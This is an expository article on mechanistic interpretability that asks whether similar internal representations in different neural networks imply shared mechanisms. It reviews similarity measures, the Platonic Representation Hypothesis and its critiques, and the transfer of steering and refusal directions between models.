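# Do similar representations mean the same mechanism? Testing neural networks by carrying interventions from one to another

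## What would it take for two networks to share a mechanism?

The mechanism behind a neural network's behaviour is the series of causal steps by which the network turns an input into that behaviour, described at a stated level of detail. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these steps by examining the numbers inside a network and by changing them. Most of their tools and findings concern one network at a time. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to whether a mechanism found in one network also operates in another. The two networks may give similar outputs. They may arrange their internal activity in similar patterns. And an intervention that changes one network's behaviour may, when researchers carry it into the other, change the other's behaviour as they predicted.

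Chat models tend to decline certain requests, a behavior called refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used the same method on each model to find one pattern of internal activity that influences whether it declines, and they tested each pattern in the model it came from. The method's success across all 13 suggests that the models have something in common, but it is weaker evidence that they decline requests by the same steps. A more direct test would be to take the pattern from one model and try it in another.

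### Basic concepts

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network with L layers as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, each later layer turns the list it receives into a new one, and the last list is the output. The numbers are called activations, and the full list at a given layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. For example, a network that sorts photographs might represent each one as 512 numbers halfway through its layers.

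Most current language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of layers that share a running vector, the residual stream. The stream begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds a result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The individual entries have no built-in meaning. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Two models could therefore run the same computation on numbers that look nothing alike, so it makes no sense to compare their streams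 entry by entry, or to copy a vector from one into the other and expect it to mean the same thing.

A direction is a vector in this space that researchers associate with a property or a behaviour. They often compute it as the difference between two averages. To find a model's refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues subtracted its average activations over harmless instructions from its average activations over harmful ones. A single direction may be too simple a picture, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate one for each set of test prompts. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a representation. For example, researchers might train a probe on labelled activations from a few hundred film reviews to separate the favourable reviews from the hostile ones.

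Probes only read. Three other techniques change what happens inside the model while it runs.

- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Google's chat model Gemma 7B and asked it for three benefits of yoga, it declined, on the ground that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".
- **Ablation** removes a direction or a component to see what depends on it. Take the direction (1, 0) out of the vector (3, 4), and (0, 4) remains. To ablate a whole component, researchers overwrite its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs.
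- **Patching** overwrites some activations with those from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving the activations of one component, and inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component has something to do with the landmark.

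The choice of inputs determines which components a patch can reveal. Both of those prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching a component that handles only the language, or only the fact that a place name should follow, has no effect. Researchers usually express the effect of a patch as a fraction. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, takes activations from "The number of a's in apple is" and inserts them into a run on the same sentence with "ada" in place of "apple". The score is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where "clean" is the model's performance on the "apple" sentence and "corrupted" is its performance on the "ada" sentence, both judged by the correct answer for "apple". The score is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean performance.

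A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do little normally but take over when an ablation disables the main component. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of what was lost. So a component can look unimportant when ablated even if it contributes the most in the intact model.

### Three levels of evidence

Output similarity is agreement between two networks in what they answer or predict. It is easy to measure because it often requires no access to their internals. It shows that the networks behave alike on the tested inputs, but not how they arrive at their answers. Sun and Toneva (2026) give an example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They implemented six procedures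 for this task as small transformers. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two count to find duplicates. From each transformer, they generated 100 variants that use the same procedure but have different architectures and weights. All 600 variants are at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone can't distinguish those that sort from those that count.

Two networks that agree on one set of inputs may still disagree on another. Klabunde and colleagues warn that networks can agree merely because the test inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

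Geometric agreement means that two networks arrange their internal representations of the same inputs in similar ways. For example, if one network places wolves close to dogs and far from teapots, the other does too. Because the individual entries of a representation are arbitrary, the usual measures ignore at least rotations of the whole space, and some ignore more (the next section gives the formulas). These measures capture which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart at a given layer, but not what later layers do with that arrangement.

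Probes have the same limitation, because a probe is a separate classifier trained afterwards and can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field. Early work largely assumed that the original model used this information, an assumption that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) questions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be confirmed with interventions.

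Two tasks can share an arrangement of concepts but use it differently. If the months of the year lie on a circle, for example, "two months later" and "three months earlier" need the same circle but different movements around it. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) distinguishes where concepts lie from the movement between them, which is supplied by a circuit (a set of connected components that together perform a task). Its experiments transplanted activations from one task's circuit into another's. Activations that supplied the right shift repaired the receiving task better than activations that supplied a wrong one.

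Geometric agreement also falls short because a similarity score depends only on two sets of representations. A claim about mechanism usually also needs a map, a function that assigns to each point in one network's space its counterpart in the other's. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia, a family of open research models, in which a random rotation spoiled a fitted map. The map's predictions became worse than always guessing the average, with R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) at about −0.96. Linear CKA, a standard similarity score, did not change, because it is calculated without the map. An acceptance test that passed a map if either number was high enough accepted 12 of 20 deliberately false candidates. The experimenters then perturbed one model, carried the perturbation through the map into the other, and compared the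 changes in output. This test rejected every false map they tried and accepted the genuine one in all four model-and-layer settings.

Causal transfer uses that kind of experiment as evidence. Researchers find an intervention in one model, the source, carry it through a map into another, the target, and check whether the target's behaviour changes as predicted. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this with refusal directions among 11 chat models from five families. They compared the carried direction with the target's native direction, found in the target itself, and with control directions of equal size that should have no particular effect, such as random ones. When the data for fitting the map included prompts of the relevant kind, the carried direction induced on average 102% of the refusals that the native direction induced, and the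 control directions at most 1%. Without such controls, the result would be hard to interpret, because a large enough push in any direction might disrupt the model.

A successful transfer shows that the carried vector plays a similar causal role in the target network, at the layer and on the prompts used. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results in general are evidence only about the inputs tested. A successful transfer also does not show what route the change takes to the output, or how precisely the intervention separated one variable from related ones.

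### A worked example

Two very small networks are enough to distinguish the three levels. Suppose that each sorts photographs by whether they show a cow, and that each represents a photograph by two numbers, (a, b). The number a is +1 if the photograph shows a cow and −1 if it doesn't, and b is +1 if it shows a pasture and −1 if it doesn't. In the data, cows and pastures always appear together, so a always equals b. Network A outputs the sign of a, and network B outputs the sign of b.

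The two networks' outputs agree on every photograph in the data. Both networks also place all cow pictures at (+1, +1) and all others at (−1, −1), 2√2 apart, so any measure of geometric agreement gives its maximum score. A probe that reads the first coordinate identifies a perfectly in both. We now flip a and leave b unchanged.

| Representation (a, b) | In the data? | Answer of A | Answer of B |
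|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | yes | cow | cow |
| (−1, −1) | yes | no cow | no cow |
| (−1, +1) | no: a flipped from the first row | no cow | cow |
| (+1, −1) | no: a flipped from the second row | cow | no cow |

Only network A changes its answer. Both networks hold a, and only A uses it.

A photograph of a cow on a beach would produce one of the flipped states, so the difference between A and B is not just an artefact of the experiment. The photograph's representation would be (+1, −1), as long as the earlier layers still register cows and pastures correctly, and A would report a cow while B would not. The intervention revealed this disagreement before either network saw such a photograph, which no amount of testing on the original data could have done.

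The example also shows how an intervention can be too coarse. The usual difference of averages is the mean representation of cow pictures minus the mean of the rest, or (+1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2). Adding it to (−1, −1) gives (+1, +1), and both networks switch to "cow". An experimenter who found this direction in A and carried it into B would record a perfect transfer, with exactly the effect of B's native direction, even though the two networks rely on different things. Because the direction changes a and b together, its success cannot show which of them matters, and testing that requires an intervention that changes a and b differently.

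### Same variable, same use, same circuit

Whether A and B share a mechanism depends on what "mechanism" means. They have the same variable, since each stores *a* in a form that a probe can read. They use that variable differently, because changing *a* alters one network's answer but not the other's. Yet "return the sign of one stored number" correctly describes both networks, and under that description they are the same.

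To ask whether two networks share a mechanism, we therefore have to specify a level of detail. Sun and Toneva point out that if we describe each network as a single box from input to output, all networks with the same outputs have the same mechanism, but if we describe them neuron by neuron, hardly any two separately trained networks do. Useful comparisons lie in between, at what cognitive scientists call the algorithmic level. The theory of causal abstraction, developed by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), gives formal conditions under which a coarser description like this is faithful to the finer one.

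Most cases fall into three levels of similarity. Two networks may hold the same variable. They may also use it in the same way, so that changing it has the same effect on what they do. Or they may have the same circuit, with corresponding components connected in corresponding ways. Networks can use a variable in the same way without having the same circuit. One well-studied task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Sun and Toneva report from earlier work that the small and medium versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 do this with the same circuit, while Pythia models of all sizes studied use a different one.

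Researchers have disagreed for longer about networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 5 + 9 gives 2. These networks represent each number as a point on a circle. One type, the "clock", adds the two angles, while another, the "pizza", averages the two points. These look like different algorithms, and for some years the finding counted against the idea that networks converge on common solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both types carry out one more abstract procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to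 a set of roughly equivalent candidates, and combining the groups' results identifies the right one. If they are right, clocks and pizzas share an algorithm but use different circuits, so the earlier and later observations can both be correct.

Even "the same circuit" can mean several things. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: in what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and which region of the space of weights or activations they occupy. Trott then followed one simple component in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. The component was an attention head (a part that moves information between tokens) that attends to the immediately preceding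 token. These heads appeared at very similar times, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their positions in the network varied considerably more, so a search at the same position in each model would often miss them.

### What depends on the answer

Whether two networks share a mechanism affects whether a finding about one also applies to the other. Trott asks which other language models are likely to have a circuit that researchers have identified in GPT-2, and what would justify that inference. Without an answer, each result can only be taken as a description of one trained network. An answer could also save researchers a great deal of work. Sun and Toneva suggest studying a small model in place of a large one when the two share an interpretation. On the task with John and Mary, their method matches the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with the 2.8-billion-parameter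 one.

The same issue arises in practice with safety tools. Building a probe for truthfulness or a steering direction for refusal usually takes labelled examples, and Armstrong and colleagues observe that developers rebuild these tools from scratch for every new model. Carrying the old tool over would take less work, but how much less depends on the tool. A refusal direction is easy to rebuild in the target model from the same prompts, so they value its transfer mainly as evidence that the mechanisms correspond. However, their carried tools for judging correctness and sentiment did better than any they could build in the target without labels.

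How much the two models must have in common also depends on the kind of tool. A monitor only reads a variable, so the target model only has to represent it, while a steering tool works only if the target also uses it. In the cow example, a monitor that reads the variable *a* would work in both networks, even when the cow is on a beach. But if an engineer tested a control on *a* in network A, then installed it in B because the outputs, geometry and probe all matched, the control would have no effect in B.

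## How similar are the representations of different models?

To measure geometric agreement, researchers run two networks on the same n inputs, pick a layer in each, and write the representations as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. A similarity measure then computes one score from the two matrices. Since the individual entries have no built-in meaning, some changes to the matrices should not affect the score, and researchers have to decide which ones. Klabunde and colleagues list the common choices: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the space, multiplying every entry by the same number, adding the same vector to every representation, and applying any invertible linear transformation, which can stretch some axes more than others.

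### Four common measures

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the dominant measure for deep networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 91 pairs of language models, defines it for matrices whose columns average to zero:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. An equivalent method computes the inner product of every pair of inputs in each network, which gives two n × n tables, and measures how well the tables match. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotations, uniform rescaling and shifts do not change it.

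The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

It is zero if some rotation turns X exactly into Y. Rescaling or shifting either matrix changes it, so researchers who want to ignore those differences first centre and rescale both matrices.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers compute the distance between every pair of inputs in X, do the same in Y, and correlate the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances. With Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, the result depends only on how the distances rank within each list, so rotating, shifting or uniformly rescaling either representation has no effect.

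Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses even less information. Let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in X, and N_Y(i) the k closest in Y. Then

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

A score of 0.3 with k = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change the score, nor does any distortion that preserves each input's set of nearest neighbours.

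A mathematical result supports treating rotated representations as equivalent. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved that two networks have the same table of pairwise similarities exactly when their activations are rotations of one shared representation. They also trained ten small image classifiers on the same data and found that rotations into a shared space accounted for 91% of the variance in the last hidden layer, though less in earlier layers. Some researchers would go further and disregard every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that all full-rank representations would then count as equivalent once neurons outnumber test inputs.

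A small example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose networks P and Q both represent each of four photographs with two numbers. The first separates animals from objects, and the second separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

| Photograph | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, indoors | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Wolf, outdoors | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Teapot, indoors | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Kettle, outdoors | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

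X holds the numbers for P, and Y holds those for Q. Their columns already average to zero. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and YᵀY has 4 and 16, so both have norm √(256 + 16) = √272. YᵀX has 8 and 8 on its diagonal, so its squared norm is 128. CKA is therefore 128/272, or about 0.47. The Procrustes distance is √8 ≈ 2.83, and RSA gives 0.5. With k = 1, mKNN is 0, because the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in P and the teapot in Q.

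But both networks represent the same two variables, and a linear map that halves the first number and doubles the second turns P into Q exactly. So even when the score is low, it may be possible to carry a direction from one network to the other through such a map.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

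Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and measured similarity by mKNN with k = 10 at the pair of layers that agreed best. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their first attempts. They also thought CKA was too strict, since it depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

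They suggested three pressures towards convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also described one possible endpoint. In an idealised world, every image or sentence records an event without losing information. A network that learns to tell observations that occur together from those that do not would then learn vectors whose inner products equal, up to a constant,

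log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This quantity measures how much more often a and b occur together than by chance. If images and text both recorded the world without loss, they would preserve these probabilities and so lead to the same inner products. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument does not strictly hold for them, as Huh and colleagues accept.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. Two years later, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still found no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

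### Distorted scores

Unrelated representations can have a high CKA score if there are many neurons and few inputs. For two independent random matrices with n rows (inputs) and d columns (neurons), the expected score is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the diagonal, which holds each input's similarity to itself, dominates both n × n tables and makes them similar.

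*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the problem by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The standard, "biased" estimate of CKA depended heavily on the number of columns, while a debiased estimate correctly showed no similarity. Untrained models can also have higher CKA than trained ones, as the next section describes, so a high score need not come from training.

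The opposite error occurs when researchers record only some of the neurons, as they must in a brain. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that correcting only for the number of inputs then gives an estimate that is too low on average. Its approximate formula puts the estimate at about half the true value when each representation has an effective dimensionality of 101 and researchers sample 100 neurons from each. This error matters less for open language models, because researchers can record every activation.

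A few very large activations can also dominate a score. Suppose two networks have one neuron each, with activations of (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four inputs. Their CKA is 0. If we add a second neuron with activations (10, −10, −10, 10) to both networks, CKA rises to 0.9999, even though the original neurons are still uncorrelated.

Some language models have activations with extreme values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, but at most 30 to 40 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. In layers with extreme values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance. *LastOPD* (2026) reports that the most active neuron in each of five models was on average 32 to 83 times as active as the median one.

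Some of these extremes are single values at very few tokens, while others are neurons with large values at many tokens. In two Llama 2 models, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found no neurons involved in both kinds, so removing one kind may leave the other. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile, and *LastOPD* repeats its CKA calculation without the most active 1% of neurons. Extreme values also distort comparisons of directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares directions for negation across languages in Google's Gemma models. It first sets the extreme dimensions to zero because they substantially inflated the similarity.

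### Calibrated scores

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the reported convergence was due to the size of the models. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also tend to be deeper, which raises the reported score further when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average.

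Their correction works with any measure. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. The shuffled scores show what the measure gives for unrelated data of the same width and sample size. If τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and the measure has a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

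For example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.83 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.25 if τ is 0.8. To correct for depth as well, they apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the best pair of layers, as they do with the real data.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and calibrated CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for mKNN.

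Neighbour overlap survives because its chance level, k/(n − 1), does not depend on the width of the models. For ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is just under 0.01. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with d/n, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 across these models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near which, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry necessarily have the same neighbours. Gröger and colleagues present their result for overall geometry as a lack of evidence for convergence, not as proof against it.

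### Larger evaluation sets

An item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are the closest 1% of a small, varied collection, and may not be very similar to it. Two models can therefore agree on them merely because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more items. In a large collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

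The overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, was 0.135 with 1,024 items and k = 10. It fell as the collection grew to a million items, and at 15 million it was 0.008. The relationship with capability also disappeared at a million items. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so these changes were not simply due to a flaw in the measure.

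When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew and was again related to capability. From this they argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian result is agreement about broad categories. This seems right for the 1,024-item test, where k = 10 is also about 1%. Their argument doesn't undermine the calibration, because the chance levels for CKA are just as high on either interpretation.

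A second experiment used photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with detailed generated captions. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the largest differences among the items. It was only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA, which uses the full ordering of distances. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words but not beyond that, so missing detail in the text explains only part of the gap.

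### Relations and distances

CKA and mKNN differ both in scale and in the information they use. CKA depends on numerical similarities across the whole set, while mKNN depends only on which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues' comparison therefore changed both at once. To separate them, the paper adds a measure that covers the whole set but does not compare the distances themselves. This measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length, and counts the links that the two trees share.

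On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also generally rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. The two measures agree partly by definition, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The result is therefore better evidence that distances are the difficulty than that the models share a large-scale layout.

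You and colleagues then required the distances to match too. They gave each shared link a weight of

w = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / t )

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link has a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter rule. The more informative finding is that the relationship with capability also weakened as the rule became stricter. More capable models agree more on which items belong together, but much less clearly on how far apart they are.

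These results come from the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection applies here too. In such a small collection, two items may be neighbours only because they share a category.

### Where the agreement is strongest

Agreement between models of the same kind is much better supported than agreement between vision and language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.5 between two language models across many early and middle layers, on 1,024 Wikipedia captions. The best score between a vision model and a language model on the same items was 0.143, which rose above 0.3 with more informative captions. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet test, six language models from different families agreed even on fine detail, ordering the items within each class almost identically, with RSA scores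 of 0.94 to 0.98. However, this agreement is on captions of photographs, and language models might agree less on other kinds of text, such as the harmful requests used to find refusal directions.

The evidence that vision and language models have similar representations is strong only for broad categories, and the similarity is confined to part of each network. Herbst and colleagues found it mainly in later layers, but it never peaked in the last one. About 100 dimensions captured most of the similarity, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models.

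Whether this agreement still grows with capability depends on the test. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the 2024 trend on reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst and colleagues attribute part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Scores on a school mathematics test had no significant correlation with agreement. These comparisons again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so the trend they support is towards agreement on broad categories.

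## Can representations agree while the computations differ?

Two models may represent the same inputs almost identically but compute different things from those representations. They may also compute the same thing from representations that look unrelated. Researchers can prove that both happen in very simple networks.

### A proof in linear networks

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden representation h = W₁x. It then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get the output, so f(x) = W₂W₁x. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ with AW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output becomes

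W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x

The function is the same for every input, but the hidden representation has changed from h to Ah. If A is a rotation, the geometry stays the same, but if A stretches some axes more than others, the distances between the inputs' representations change.

For example, a change of this kind turns P's representations of the four photographs in the previous section into Q's. If Q's next layer undoes the change, the two networks give identical answers, although their CKA is only 0.47. If P instead stored (±10, ±1) and Q stored (±1, ±10), CKA would be 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can be arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function.

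In the opposite case, two networks share W₁ and differ only in W₂. Their hidden representations are identical, so every similarity measure gives its maximum score, but their outputs differ.

These examples don't show which of the many equivalent networks have a geometry that reflects the task. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all pairs of weight matrices that reach the lowest possible training error. They distinguished four types of solution by what else the weights minimise.

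| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Do the training data determine the similarities between inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | the size of the whole function, ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | the hidden activations and the output weights, ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | all the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

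Braun and colleagues call the first two types task-agnostic, because their hidden layers can take almost any arrangement. In one example, the network places items from a hierarchy in the shape of an elephant and still gives the right outputs. The last two types are task-specific, and each has only one possible arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections. These two arrangements usually differ, so even two task-specific networks with the same function can have an imperfect RSA score.

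This affects linear predictivity, a common method of comparing networks with each other and with brains. Researchers fit a linear regression from one system's activations to the other's and often interpret a high R² as a sign that the two process information similarly. Braun and colleagues found that R² was slightly higher on average between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions, but it depended mainly on the type of solution. Task-agnostic networks keep information about the input that the task doesn't require, so their activations predict those of other networks fairly well, even networks with a different function. Task-specific networks discard that information, so their activations predict those of task-agnostic networks poorly, even when both compute the same function.

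The proof shows what is possible but doesn't establish what training usually produces. Braun and colleagues also looked for conditions that favour task-specific solutions. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise requires these solutions. Robustness to weight noise does, because the expected error then grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², which only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. Two networks may therefore have similar representations because both had to tolerate small errors in their weights, or because their training favoured small weights.

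Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Adding a hidden neuron with no connections to later neurons changes the representation but not the output. Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image.

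Differences can also arise during training. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained image networks on the same digits and rewarded neurons in some of the networks for specialising in a single digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and CKA was 0.976 with or without the specialisation. But in the specialised networks, different digits relied on more separate sets of neurons, and accuracy on heavily blurred images was 28% instead of 32%, a small difference that CKA did not detect. The evidence for the internal difference is indirect, because Bertram and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients instead of intervening on it.

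### What the usable-information argument proves

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity. This seems to contradict the claim that representations can agree while the computations differ, but the result depends on how the paper defines the two kinds of similarity.

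Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the representations in two networks. The conditional mutual information I(task; Z₂ | Z₁) is the amount that Z₂ adds to what Z₁ already tells us about the correct answer. The representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds anything to the other:

I(task; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(task; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

They are representationally similar if the same is true of the whole input:

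I(input; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(input; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

If Z₂ gives no further information about the input once we know Z₁, it also gives no further information about anything calculated from the input. The implication therefore holds for every task whose correct answer depends only on the input.

The same reasoning gives a hierarchy of tasks, in which similarity on a fine task implies similarity on coarser versions of it. If two representations contain the same information about a dog's breed, they also contain the same information about whether the animal is a dog. Almudévar and Ortega tested this on photographs from 100 classes in 20 broader groups, and functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the classes. Similarity on a coarse task doesn't imply similarity on a finer one, because two networks can both keep what the coarse task requires and discard different details.

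These definitions concern the information in a representation, not the network's answers. The part of a network that turns a representation into an answer is called a head, and a "perfect" head extracts all the information available. Almudévar and Ortega state that functionally similar representations would lead to equivalent predictions given perfect heads. A trained network's head, however, may ignore much of that information. The two cow classifiers in the first section have identical representations, so they count as functionally similar for every task, even though only one of them uses the cow.

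Almost any two language models count as representationally similar under the definitions, even if one is trained and the other is not. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt a different representation at its last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training by gradient descent. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the prompt from either model's representation, so neither representation adds information to the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA to the field, rejected mutual information as a similarity measure on related grounds, because it is the same between any two layers of a fully invertible network.

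Almudévar and Ortega therefore also give a version based on usable information, which counts only what a limited family of functions, such as linear maps, can extract. It requires that the family contain a lossless map in each direction between the two representations, and that combining two functions from the family give another member of it. Suppose that such a map ψ turns Z₁ into Z₂, and that h₂ is the second network's head. Then

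h₂(ψ(Z₁)) = h₂(Z₂)

so the first network's representation can support everything the second network does. The argument never mentions the first network's own head, so it can't tell us what the first network does with Z₁.

The two results are compatible because Braun and colleagues use "function" for the outputs a network actually gives, while Almudévar and Ortega use it for what a suitable head could predict. If we allow all linear maps, h and Ah are equivalent representations even when their CKA is low. Two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ are also equivalent in this sense, although their outputs differ.

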